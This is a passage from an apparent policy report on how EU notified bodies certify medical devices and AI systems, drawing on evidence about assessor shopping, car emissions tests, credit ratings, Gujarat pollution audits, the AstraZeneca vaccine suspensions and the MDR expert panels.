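Nobody has measured how often companies choose a notified body because they expect it to be lenient. Researchers have found that false passes are common in car inspections and pollution audits, where customers choose and pay their assessor, and that competition for customers makes false passes more likely. Medical device makers have probably had fewer chances to shop for a lenient assessor, because notified bodies were scarce for years, but that shortage may be easing.

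### When does choosing become shopping?

A company can ask several notified bodies what evidence each would want before it applies. It can withdraw an application that is going badly and start again elsewhere. It can prefer a particular country, which matters most for medicines, where the company picks the reference member state. It can also compare waiting times, fees and expertise.

These actions are assessor shopping only if the company wants an easier verdict. The maker of the chest-scan tool might ask three bodies whether their reviewers understand image recognition because it wants a competent assessment, and the most competent body could be the strictest. A company might also withdraw because the assessor has left its file unread for eight months.

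An assessor that skips expensive tests can charge less, so a company that chooses on price alone may end up with a lenient assessor without intending to.

Companies are unlikely to admit that they wanted leniency, so researchers look for indirect signs. If customers shop for leniency, an assessor should lose business after failing a customer, and assessors with many rivals should pass more cases than those with few. Neither pattern should appear among assessors whose customers can't switch.

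### What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Article 53 of the MDR, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, forbids a manufacturer from applying to two notified bodies in parallel for the same assessment. If the manufacturer withdraws its application before the decision, that notified body must inform all the others through an electronic system. When the manufacturer applies again, it must declare the withdrawal and give information about any earlier refusal.

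The manufacturer may still apply to a second body, which doesn't have to follow the first body's decision but will know what to examine. If the first body refused a scan-reading tool because of its results on older scanners, for example, the second will probably check those results early.

Under the AI Act's own procedure, which differs slightly and mostly concerns biometric systems, the developer must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other notified body. Both the application on the quality management system (text on Springlex's *Annex 7*) and the one on technical documentation (text reproduced by Blue Note Logic) must include this declaration.

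Article 45 of the Act requires each body to tell the others which quality system approvals it has refused, suspended or withdrawn, and which certificates it has refused, suspended, withdrawn or restricted (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Bodies that assess the same types of AI system must also share relevant information about negative results, and about positive ones on request (activeMind.legal). They must protect applicants' confidential information when they do.

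| What the applicant does | Medical devices (MDR) | AI Act's own procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to two bodies at once | Forbidden | Must declare that it has not done so |
| Withdraws before a decision | Body tells the others, and applicant tells the next body | Article 45 has no express duty to report it |
| Applies again after a refusal | Must tell the next body about the refusal | First body must have told the others |
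| Asks several bodies for informal views | No duty to report it | No duty to report it |

The weak point of the AI Act is that a developer expecting a refusal could withdraw its application before there is anything to report. The withdrawal mentioned in Article 45 is an assessment body taking back an approval, not a developer withdrawing an application.

The developer's declaration might prevent this, depending on what counts as "the same application". On a strict reading, a developer that had once applied to any assessor could never again truthfully sign the declaration for that system, even if it had withdrawn for an innocent reason. Legislators probably meant only to stop simultaneous applications. On a loose reading, a developer could rewrite a few pages and argue that its application was new.

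These rules mostly don't cover informal enquiries that a manufacturer makes before applying. However, the EU's questions and answers for device assessors, *Medical Devices*, bar notified bodies from offering certain services before an application, such as a review of clinical data. Once the manufacturer has applied, everything the body does counts as part of the assessment, so a withdrawal at that stage triggers the duty to inform other bodies. A copy of the document on the European Commission's website describes such guidance as the responsible authorities' agreed interpretation, though not compulsory.

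A body can still quote a price and a timetable and describe its general approach, so a manufacturer can compare different bodies' answers, much as the reporters with the fake hip did. A consultant who has taken dozens of files through different bodies could tell the manufacturer similar things without contacting any of them.

If manufacturers shop, they probably do so mostly at this early stage, because notified bodies refuse only about 3% of device applications. For diagnostic tests, which have their own regulation, RAPS reported 49 refusals in March 2023 but seven in June 2024.

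### How honest assessors can produce inflated results

Shopping can inflate results even if every assessor is honest and none is lenient. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) argued this about credit ratings, which investors use to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower, or *issuer*, usually pays for the rating.

In their model, each agency's forecast of an asset's value may be too high or too low but is right on average. The issuer then chooses which rating to publish and prefers the highest, so published ratings are too high on average.

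Suppose a chest-scan tool finds 88% of tumours and needs to find 90% to pass. Three assessors test it on different scans. Each test is equally likely to give 85%, 88% or 91%, so each assessor is right on average and has a one-in-three chance of passing the tool.

If the developer can see all three results and choose which to use, it needs only one of them to be 91%. The chance that all three fall short is (2/3)³, or 8 in 27, so the tool passes about 70% of the time. The best of the three results averages 90%, two points above the true figure. An inspector who checked any one assessor's work would find nothing wrong with it.

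The inflation depends on how much honest assessors differ. If each test gave 87%, 88% or 89% instead, the best of three would average about 88.7% and the tool would never pass. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why inflated ratings became a problem only recently, although issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. As assets became more complex, honest forecasts differed more and issuers gained more from shopping. An AI system that must meet loosely worded requirements is more like a complex asset than a simple one.

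The model doesn't fit notified bodies exactly, because the ban on parallel applications stops a developer from collecting three verdicts and using the best. The developer can collect only informal views. If those views don't predict how each body would eventually decide, asking three bodies instead of one leaves the tool's chance of passing at one in three. The ban is therefore useful even though developers can still seek informal views, provided those views are a poor guide to verdicts.

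### Car inspections in New York

Some of the best evidence that competition makes assessors lenient comes from car emissions tests. New York State licenses private garages, dealers and petrol stations to do the tests, and fixes the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

For each station, they counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and the area. Each additional rival raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, each rival turned about one failure in 80 into a pass. The first rival had a larger effect than later ones, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

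Crowded districts could have higher pass rates for other reasons, such as neighboring mechanics sharing tricks. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, such as police cars or utility vans, and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

The kinds of car that benefited also suggest cheating. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the memory of the car's diagnostic system, but the system then takes time to repeat its checks. The rules let cars built before 2001 take the test with two checks incomplete and newer cars with only one, so this worked better on older cars. Competition raised pass rates for older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. It also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to change stations.

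Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year, so stations had good reason to fear losing customers. Stations less than a year old responded far more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did, probably because the new stations had few regular customers and could not attract more with a lower price.

All this happened while the state was actively supervising the stations. It carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

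Notified bodies also depend on repeat business, since clients pay for yearly audits, renewals and assessments of new products. But most testing stations also sold repairs, so they had more to gain from a loyal customer than the test fee. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, compared with $11 or $27 for the test. Notified bodies are not allowed to sell advice to their clients, and they leave a long written record that an authority can read. The New York study is good evidence that competition for clients pushes towards leniency, but poor evidence of how large the effect would be among notified bodies.

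### Credit ratings when a third agency grew

Standard & Poor's and Moody's dominated the rating of US corporate bonds until a smaller agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

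Where Fitch gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose. A fairly typical increase in Fitch's share (one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points) was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and controlled for its financial data, the figure fell to about one in nine, and the result became statistically weaker.

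The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. In one analysis, where Fitch's share was low, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ones, compared with 2.2 times where its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn argue that shopping doesn't explain this. Standard & Poor's and Moody's rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't get rid of a bad rating by going to Fitch. Issuers did seem to add a Fitch rating when their other two ratings were low, but this can't explain why Standard & Poor's and Moody's raised their own ratings.

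Becker and Milbourn think the more likely cause is that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so agencies had less reason to protect it. If they are right, assessors can become more lenient as competition grows, even when few clients can shop around.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) disputes this finding, reporting that it is sensitive to how one controls for differences between industries. Competition also doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurance companies' ratings that found better information after a second rater entered the market. The credit rating evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence from car inspections, where the fleet stations and the 2001 rule change exclude many other explanations.

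### Medicines agencies that compete for work

Public authorities can compete for applicants too. The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis studied European drug regulation in the 1990s and argued in *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000) that national agencies had come to compete, largely on speed, for companies' applications and the fees that came with them.

An agency may be fast because it has more staff or is better organised, not because it is lenient. But reviewers with less time will probably miss more, and an agency that depends on fees may hesitate to annoy the companies that pay them. Companies with weak applications may have sought out such agencies, which might partly explain Denmark's high failure rate in disputes.

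A device maker or AI developer has less reason to seek out an assessor in a particular country, because a certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU. The country still matters indirectly, since the national authority that designates and monitors the notified body may be strict or lax. Notified bodies can also choose where to set up, so a lax authority could attract them as well as the companies seeking certificates.

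### Can manufacturers afford to be choosy?

Manufacturers have had little choice of assessor for much of the MDR's history. According to the Commission's 2025 reform proposal, very few bodies had been designated when the regulation took effect in 2021, which created bottlenecks in certification. The EU later gave manufacturers more time to move their existing devices to the new rules. Team-NB (2023) warned that this extension would not be enough on its own, and urged manufacturers to submit complete applications as soon as possible to avoid a new rush near the deadline.

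In a market like that, many manufacturers probably took the first body that had room for them. A manufacturer that doesn't like its assessor's questions also has to consider that switching would mean another long wait.

Manufacturers can still shop for a lenient assessor when assessors are scarce. If one body is known to be lenient, a manufacturer with a doubtful product may be willing to wait for it, while manufacturers with good products go wherever the queue is shortest. The lenient body would then assess the worst products. Manufacturers can also still ask around before they join a queue.

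The shortage may be ending, too. According to the 2025 proposal, 51 bodies are designated under the MDR. RAPS counted 26,185 applications by June 2024, and a year later the total was 29,439, an increase of about 3,250, or 64 per body. That is well below the earlier pace. Much of the earlier work came from manufacturers moving old devices to the new rules, and once that work is finished, bodies that hired reviewers for it will need other clients.

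AI assessment will probably start with a shortage of assessors as well, especially for biometric systems, where few bodies have experience. Developers will also need a body with the right designation codes, which will narrow their choice further. The risk of assessor shopping should therefore be lowest in the first years and grow as more bodies obtain designations.

Governments could shorten queues by adding notified bodies, but the New York study suggests that adding rivals can make assessors more lenient even when there are already several. Hiring more reviewers at existing bodies would avoid adding rivals, but those bodies would still compete for clients once the backlog was gone.

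### Assigning and paying auditors centrally in Gujarat

If the problem is that applicants choose and pay their assessors, someone else could choose and pay them instead. Researchers tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

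Under the system's existing safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But before the experiment, factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

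*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the auditing rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the findings. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.

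In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The engineers also re-checked some factories under the old rules, without telling their auditors. These auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but high enough to look plausible.

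| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as compliant, compared with re-checks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many factories as just within the limit.

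Some factories also polluted less once they could no longer count on a false report. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

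### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't settle this, because every factory under the new rules was subject to all the changes at once. No group had random assignment without re-checks, or re-checks without central payment. There are still reasons to favour some explanations over others.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new rules, so better auditors can't be the whole explanation.

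Higher pay alone is also unlikely to have made auditors honest. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the average market price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing so. Without checks, an auditor who cared only about money could have kept the higher fee and continued to invent readings. The fee probably still had to rise so that auditors could afford to do the work.

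The accuracy bonus seems to have helped improve reporting in the second year, but Duflo and colleagues' evidence for this comes from comparisons that were not randomized, so it is weaker than the evidence for their main result.

That leaves random assignment and re-checks, which probably depended on each other. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients, and the re-checks would have had to outweigh that incentive. If auditors had been randomly assigned but not re-checked, a factory could have bribed whichever auditor arrived. The New York tests fit this reasoning, since the state fixed the price but let drivers choose the station, and stations competed on leniency instead of price. A government that adopted only one part of the Gujarat package should not expect the same results.

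### Would central assignment work for notified bodies?

For the chest-scan tool, a central office could pick a notified body at random from those with the right designation codes and pay it from a fund that all applicants contribute to. A second body could rerun a sample of the tests on an exact copy of the software, which is easier than remeasuring a factory's emissions, because those change over time.

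The engineers could measure how far each auditor's smoke reading was from the true value, but much of a notified body's work is harder to re-check. For example, there is no true value against which to check a judgment that a tool's accuracy is "appropriate". A bonus for agreeing with the second assessor could teach bodies to guess what others would say, instead of rewarding the right answer.

Setting the fee would also be difficult. If it were too low, bodies would have the same reason to skip work that Gujarat's auditors had under the old rules. AI systems vary much more than textile factories, so the office would need a scale of fees that reflected the difficulty of each assessment.

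Random assignment also prevents developers from choosing an assessor for good reasons, such as its knowledge of the technology or its availability. The office could restrict the draw to assessors with suitable experience and free capacity. In a specialised field that might leave only one or two candidates, and the draw would then achieve little.

Even a good system for assigning assessors would not make lenient assessors stricter. In the earlier illustration with ten assessors, it would stop developers from choosing the lenient one, but a tenth of unsafe systems would still go to it by chance.

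The EU will soon try part of this, when the Commission starts picking the notified body for some of the systems that the AI Office supervises. The rule does not itself require random selection or re-checks, and the Commission could keep picking the same body. Few systems are likely to take this route, so it will be a long time before anyone can tell whether the bodies the Commission picks are stricter than those developers pick.

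## What do split verdicts do to trust?

When European governments disagreed over AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in March 2021, confidence in that vaccine fell sharply in several countries. Willingness to get any COVID-19 vaccine fell less, and the effect seems to have been brief. The clot reports and the suspensions came so close together that nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the disagreement itself. There is much less evidence about hospitals and other buyers, who may never learn that assessors disagree.

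The effect of a split verdict on trust depends on who is doing the trusting. The public can rarely check a product, so it has to rely on what authorities say. A hospital can test a chest-scan tool before buying it. An authority that has to accept another authority's decision may be able to see the evidence behind it and ask questions.

### Europe splits over a vaccine

*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) describes a dispute over a COVID-19 vaccine that took less than two weeks. Austria suspended one batch on 7 March because of possible side effects. On 11 March, Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using the vaccine altogether after reports of blood clots, and the EMA opened an investigation. By 16 March, 17 EU countries had suspended it, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain.

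The World Health Organization (WHO) said the others carried on, having "considered the same information" (WHO, 2021). Both WHO and the EMA advised countries to continue, according to the BBC's *Covid-19*.

On 18 March, EMA's safety committee announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that it did not increase the overall risk of clots, according to a summary by Belgium's medicines agency, AFMPS (2021). But the vaccine might be linked to some very rare kinds of clot. Doctors had reported 12 cases of a clot in the veins that drain the brain among people under 50, where the committee would have expected one or two.

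EMA's statement ended most of the suspensions, and fifteen governments reinstated the vaccine within hours. But national authorities continued to differ on who should get it. Denmark and Norway never reinstated it, and 12 of the 28 countries in a later study restricted it for younger people from April.

Neither side had clearly made a mistake. The EMA was judging whether the benefits outweighed the risks, while the suspending countries were deciding whether to wait a week for more information. The answer also depended on the patient's age and on whether a country had enough other vaccines.

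### How far did confidence fall?

The polling company YouGov asked people in late February and again in March whether they thought the AstraZeneca vaccine was safe. The table gives the results from YouGov's *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy*.

| Country | Thought it safe, February | Thought it safe, March |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spain | 59% | 38% |
| Italy | 54% | 36% |
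| Germany | 43% | 32% |
| France | 33% | 23% |
| Britain | 81% | 77% |

Views of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not change.

Studies of people's willingness to take any COVID-19 vaccine found smaller effects. *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance* (Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt, 2021) used daily surveys already under way in eight Western countries to compare 10 March, the day before the Nordic suspensions, with the following six days. Willingness fell by 8 percentage points on average. It fell by 11 points in the five countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine that week, and hardly changed in the three that never did (Hungary, the UK and the US). Willingness had partly recovered by April. The baseline is uncertain, though, because it comes from a single day's answers from roughly 70 people in each country.

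In *Information and vaccine hesitancy*, Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues (2022) studied a much larger sample of 35,390 unvaccinated people in 28 countries. They counted people as hesitant if they said they were unlikely to take a vaccine. After the suspensions, hesitancy rose by 5 to 7 points more in the countries that suspended the vaccine than in the others. The lower figure comes from models that adjust for trust in institutions. The suspensions may themselves have reduced that trust, so the adjustment could hide part of their effect, and the higher figure is probably the better estimate.

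Carrieri and colleagues analysed the same survey week by week. Hesitancy rose by 4 points, mostly for one week. The increase came mainly from people with little trust in science, while those with high trust barely reacted. The survey recruited people partly through Facebook advertisements, so neither analysis has a fully representative sample.

Two national studies found no general fall in willingness to be vaccinated. In the Netherlands, de Vries, Claassen and colleagues surveyed people shortly before the AstraZeneca suspension and again after vaccinations resumed (*The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, 2022). Trust in the vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 on a five-point scale, but intentions did not change. In Denmark, Aarhus University reports that about 1,500 people were as willing to be vaccinated in late March as in February, although they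 rated the safety of AstraZeneca's vaccine at just over five out of ten and Pfizer's at above eight.

Petersen and colleagues object that acceptance had been rising since December, so the same level in February and late March could hide a rise followed by a fall. This is a fair criticism of the Danish comparison, but it applies less to the Dutch one, which is consistent with a dip that ended within a couple of weeks.

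### Did fewer people get vaccinated?

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, measured what people did rather than what they said. Over 15 weeks, they compared nine countries that never paused the vaccine with 19 that paused and later resumed it. The share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

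That result is less reassuring than it sounds. A calculation from the reported p-value of 0.86 suggests that the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about six points to a rise of about five. Vaccines were also scarce that spring, and if ten people want each dose, several can change their minds without affecting the number of vaccinations.

In Italy, people did turn away from the AstraZeneca vaccine itself. *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* (Deiana, Geraci and colleagues, 2022) found that AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccinations had followed the same pattern until Italy suspended AstraZeneca for four days. For three weeks afterwards, Italians received almost 60 fewer AstraZeneca doses a day per 100,000 people. The study found that the vaccination rate was 60% below what the earlier trend implied, and that the slowdown was weaker in regions with more COVID-19.

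Jain and Lorgelly found no such fall for AstraZeneca's vaccine, probably in part because they compared countries, whereas the Italian study compared vaccines within one country. They acknowledge that their comparison would miss any damage to the vaccine's reputation that crossed borders.

### Clots, suspensions or disagreement?

People in the suspending countries learned at almost the same time that some recipients had developed dangerous clots, that their own government had stopped using the vaccine, and that other authorities thought the suspension was unnecessary. Any of these could have lowered confidence.

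Britain offers a partial test, because people there read about the clots and the foreign suspensions while their own government kept using the AstraZeneca vaccine. Comerford, Olivarius and colleagues surveyed 241 people just before the story reached the front pages and 305 just after (*Did Negative News Regarding the Oxford AstraZeneca Vaccine end in Vaccine Hesitancy?*). Among those not yet vaccinated, 83% of the first group and 86% of the second intended to get a vaccine. The samples were too small to rule out a fall of about four points, but a large fall is unlikely.

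So visible disagreement between authorities doesn't always reduce confidence, at least when people's own authority stands by the product. But Britain was an unusually favourable case, because researchers at Oxford had helped develop the vaccine and millions of Britons had already received it without trouble.

Petersen and colleagues found that a country's own decision to suspend mattered. In Germany, France, Italy and Sweden, willingness fell by a further 7 points after the national suspension. But some of the decline came earlier, when only other governments had acted. Foreign suspensions may therefore reduce willingness too, although the clot reports came out at the same time and could explain some of that early decline.

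To isolate the effect of disagreement, researchers would need to know what would have happened if every European country had suspended the vaccine together. Confidence might have fallen further, since nobody would have been defending the vaccine. The suspensions are better evidence of what happens when an authority withdraws its approval than of the effect of disagreement itself.

The end of the dispute has the same problem. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) surveyed 696 people in and around Luxembourg for *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* They compared answers from just before and just after EMA's press conference at 5 p.m. on 18 March, and estimated that willingness to get vaccinated rose by almost 50 points.

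Governments reinstated the vaccine within hours of that press conference, so the estimate combines the effects of both events. Its direction is believable, but its size isn't, because willingness in the larger surveys had fallen by roughly 4 to 11 points and so had much less to recover. The main estimate also relies on only 132 people who answered close to the cut-off, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 93 points.

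### What experiments show about open disagreement

Experiments can isolate the effect of what people hear about experts, but most of the available ones test agreement rather than disagreement. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) told some of 206 American adults that 90% of medical scientists agree vaccines are safe, which increased support for vaccination. Later experiments in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* used a similar message about COVID-19 vaccines, with a figure of 97%. People who thought scientists agreed were more supportive to begin with, but telling people about the agreement had no detectable effect on support.

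If news of agreement has little effect on trust, news of disagreement may also have less effect than officials fear, though people often react more strongly to bad news than to good.

The results are more encouraging for admitting a product's faults than for disagreeing about it. Petersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which openness about a vaccine's negative features made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. An authority that hides its doubts may therefore gain some acceptance now but lose trust later. *Expertise, Disagreement, and Trust in Vaccine Science and Policy* (2025) also argues that failing to acknowledge disagreement among experts can undermine trust, though this is an argument, not an experimental finding.

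People still find contradictory advice hard to use. *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of interview studies, found that inconsistent information confused people and led some to doubt it. Those with unanswered questions wanted one official source they could trust.

An endorsement from a higher authority doesn't always override people's existing preferences. In an American experiment described by Pharmaceutical Commerce (2024), people preferred vaccines from countries they liked, and a WHO endorsement did not remove that preference.

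### One vaccine, two neighbours

Authorities disagreed about the Russian vaccine Sputnik V before people had received it. Hungary's government ordered 2 million doses, and 5 million of China's Sinopharm vaccine, without waiting for EMA's approval (*The roots of COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*). Sputnik V was not obviously a bad vaccine, since a trial in the *Lancet* had found it 91.6% effective and 68 countries had approved it by mid-2021, according to *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V*.

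Hungarians divided largely along party lines over which authority to believe. Government supporters were more willing to accept a vaccine that only their own government had approved (*Two-Tailed Dogs, Social Unrest and COVID-19 Vaccination*). Opposition mayors in Budapest asked for only EMA-approved vaccines in their districts (*No Common Ground*).

The row did not stop the vaccination campaign. Hungary had the second-highest vaccination rate in Europe in March and April 2021, perhaps because of the extra doses, but had dropped to 20th by October (*Sociodemographic determinants of vaccination and willingness to pay for COVID-19 vaccines*). Outright refusal stayed at about 14–16% during the year (*Socioeconomic determinants and reasons for non-acceptance to vaccination recommendations*). The later slowdown could reflect distrust, or Hungary may have reached most of its willing population sooner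 than other countries.

Slovakia also bought Sputnik V, but in April 2021 its medicines agency reported that the doses it had received did not match those described in the *Lancet*, and that it lacked the data to judge the vaccine's benefits and risks. The prime minister, Igor Matovič, had already lost his post over the purchase. The government had a Hungarian laboratory test the doses and started using them in June. Few people signed up, and Slovakia sold most of the doses back to Russia.

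The Slovak agency wanted to see the evidence itself rather than rely on a neighbour's approval. National authorities have less freedom with AI systems and medical devices. If they distrust a foreign notified body, they can't refuse its certificates in advance and can only inspect the products more closely once they are on sale.

### What can a hospital learn from a certificate?

The vaccine disputes were front-page news, but a hospital considering a chest-scan tool sees one CE marking and cannot know whether another notified body would have refused it. If some bodies are lenient, this is a problem for buyers even when no assessors have openly disagreed.

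Suppose a strict body and a lenient body certify equal numbers of tools, and 2% of the strict body's tools have a serious flaw, compared with 20% of the lenient body's. A hospital loses €300,000 if it buys a flawed tool. The expected loss is then €6,000 for a tool from the strict body and €60,000 for one from the lenient body. A hospital that can't tell the bodies apart faces an expected loss of €33,000 per tool.

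If the hospital can run its own test for €20,000 and the test catches every flaw, it should test every tool it buys. Half of those tests are wasteful, because the tools the strict body approved aren't worth testing at that price. If a hundred hospitals consider the same tool, they may all repeat the same test.

If the test costs €40,000, the hospital should test nothing and offer up to €33,000 less for every tool. The discount penalises the strict body's clients, whose tools warrant only €6,000 off. Skipping the test also lets flawed tools through, because a hospital that could tell which certificates came from the lenient body would test those tools even at €40,000. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in 1970, with used cars as his example. When buyers can't recognise quality, sellers have less reason to pay for it, and a manufacturer has less reason to choose a strict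 assessor.

A hospital can use the four-digit number beside a tool's CE marking to look up who certified it, but this doesn't help much without a public record of how each certifier's approved products have performed.

No published study appears to have examined whether hospitals that buy medical AI trust some notified bodies more than others. Evidence that hospitals test AI tools themselves wouldn't answer the question, because a careful hospital would do so even if every notified body were excellent, since its scanners and patients may differ from those in the manufacturer's studies. A better test would be to show hospital buyers descriptions of tools that differ only in the notified body, and see whether this changes which tools they choose or the prices they would pay.

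Secrecy may protect public confidence for years, but that confidence is partly undeserved. The differences are most likely to come out after a product has harmed people, as TÜV Rheinland's paper-based audits did after the PIP scandal. In March 2021, EMA could explain the evidence within a week, and the vaccine's defenders had a strong case. After a device failure, hospitals could use the notified body's four-digit number to find other products it had certified and test those first. But if they could not tell whether other bodies were stricter, they would have reason to doubt the rest of their certified products too.

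## Would a central scrutiny panel reduce the differences?

A central panel could narrow the differences between notified bodies, but the EU's existing panels for medical devices have probably read too few files to have had much effect. In their first five years they screened 277 files and gave 31 opinions, and a notified body can depart from an opinion if it explains why. The panels would not review the chest-scan tool, because by law they receive only certain implants, devices that deliver or remove medicines, and diagnostic tests.

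### From notified body to panel and back

The panels are a political compromise. During the negotiations that led to the MDR, members of Parliament's public health committee were split over whether devices should need central authorisation before sale, according to Citeline's *EU Parliament’s Public Health Committee Debates Device Reform Proposal*. Notified bodies kept the decision, but the panels, made up of specialists appointed by the Commission, gained the right to comment first.

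The procedure covers class III implants and class IIb devices that put medicines into the body or take them out, such as some infusion pumps. Article 54 of the MDR exempts certificate renewals and minor modifications of a device the manufacturer already sells. It also exempts device types whose clinical evaluation is covered by a common specification, though few such specifications exist.

The notified body first reviews the clinical evidence and writes a report on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whether the evidence fits the intended use, and what follow-up the manufacturer plans. It then sends the report and the manufacturer's clinical file to the panels' secretariat at EMA.

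Under Annex IX of the MDR, the experts have 21 days to decide whether the file needs an opinion. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* lists the grounds: the device is novel, there are significant health concerns about its components or the effects of a failure, or reports of serious incidents have increased. If the experts see no need for an opinion, the notified body may go ahead. Otherwise, a specialist panel must give its opinion within 60 days of receiving the file. If the panel misses that deadline, the notified body may go ahead without the opinion. EMA's *Overview on medical devices* (2024) counts 11 specialist panels, including one for diagnostic tests.

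A critical opinion doesn't block the certificate. The body must give it "due consideration" and, where necessary, restrict the device to certain patients, shorten the certificate's validity or require a follow-up study. If the body rejects the advice, it must fully justify doing so, and the Commission must publish the justification with the opinion.

A parallel procedure covers diagnostic tests in class D, the highest risk class, which includes tests that screen donated blood for HIV. The notified body must consult the panel when a test is the first of its type and no common specification exists. There is no screening step, so the experts give their views on every eligible test. The panels completed 15 of these consultations in 2021 but only seven in the next four years, probably because the Commission adopted common specifications for several kinds of test in 2022.

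Class D tests also undergo a much stronger check. Where the EU has designated a reference laboratory for that kind of test, the laboratory itself tests the product, and the notified body may not issue a certificate if the result is unfavourable.

### Thirty-one opinions in five years

The table combines EMA's *Key figures in 2024* with the agency's figures for the following year.

| Year | Device files screened | Opinions finalised |
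|---|---:|---:|
| 2021 | 9 | 3 |
| 2022 | 29 | 7 |
| 2023 | 48 | 1 |
| 2024 | 73 | 6 |
| 2025 | 118 | 14 |

EMA also gives slightly different numbers for 2025, with 115 files screened and 11 of those needing an opinion. Some of the 14 opinions may have concerned files that arrived in 2024.

The panels gave an opinion on about one in nine of the files they screened. Notified bodies had received 29,439 applications under the MDR by June 2025, so the panels screened fewer than one in a hundred and gave opinions on about one in a thousand. These were among the riskiest devices, so the coverage is somewhat better than it sounds, but panels see almost none of a notified body's work.

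Citeline's *Ten Expert Panel Opinions Published* reports that most of the first ten opinions recommended more clinical data and a review of the device's risks. In most cases, therefore, a notified body had finished reviewing evidence that a panel considered incomplete.

That is some of the best evidence that two sets of reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same device file. But it is poor evidence of how often they would disagree, because the screening experts pick out the files most likely to raise doubts. Panel members also don't pay for the extra trials they recommend, so they may ask for more than the law requires.

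Nobody outside the process can tell how often an opinion changed a certificate. EMA publishes an opinion only after the notified body has finished its assessment. EMA's list of 21 August (EMA, 2026) shows 16 opinions still awaiting publication, the oldest from November 2024. Eleven were from 2025, so most of that year's opinions were still unpublished. An eye implant on the July list (EMA, 2026) was no longer listed in August, only ten weeks after its opinion.

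The long waits could be good news if manufacturers are running the studies the panels asked for. They could also mean that notified bodies are slow, or that manufacturers have lost interest in the European market.

Even a published opinion doesn't show what the notified body would have decided without it. To judge the opinion's effect, an outsider would need the draft decision, the correspondence and the final certificate, and most of this is confidential. After a critical opinion, a notified body is supposed to consider restricting the certificate, but too few have shared records of such restrictions to show whether they do.

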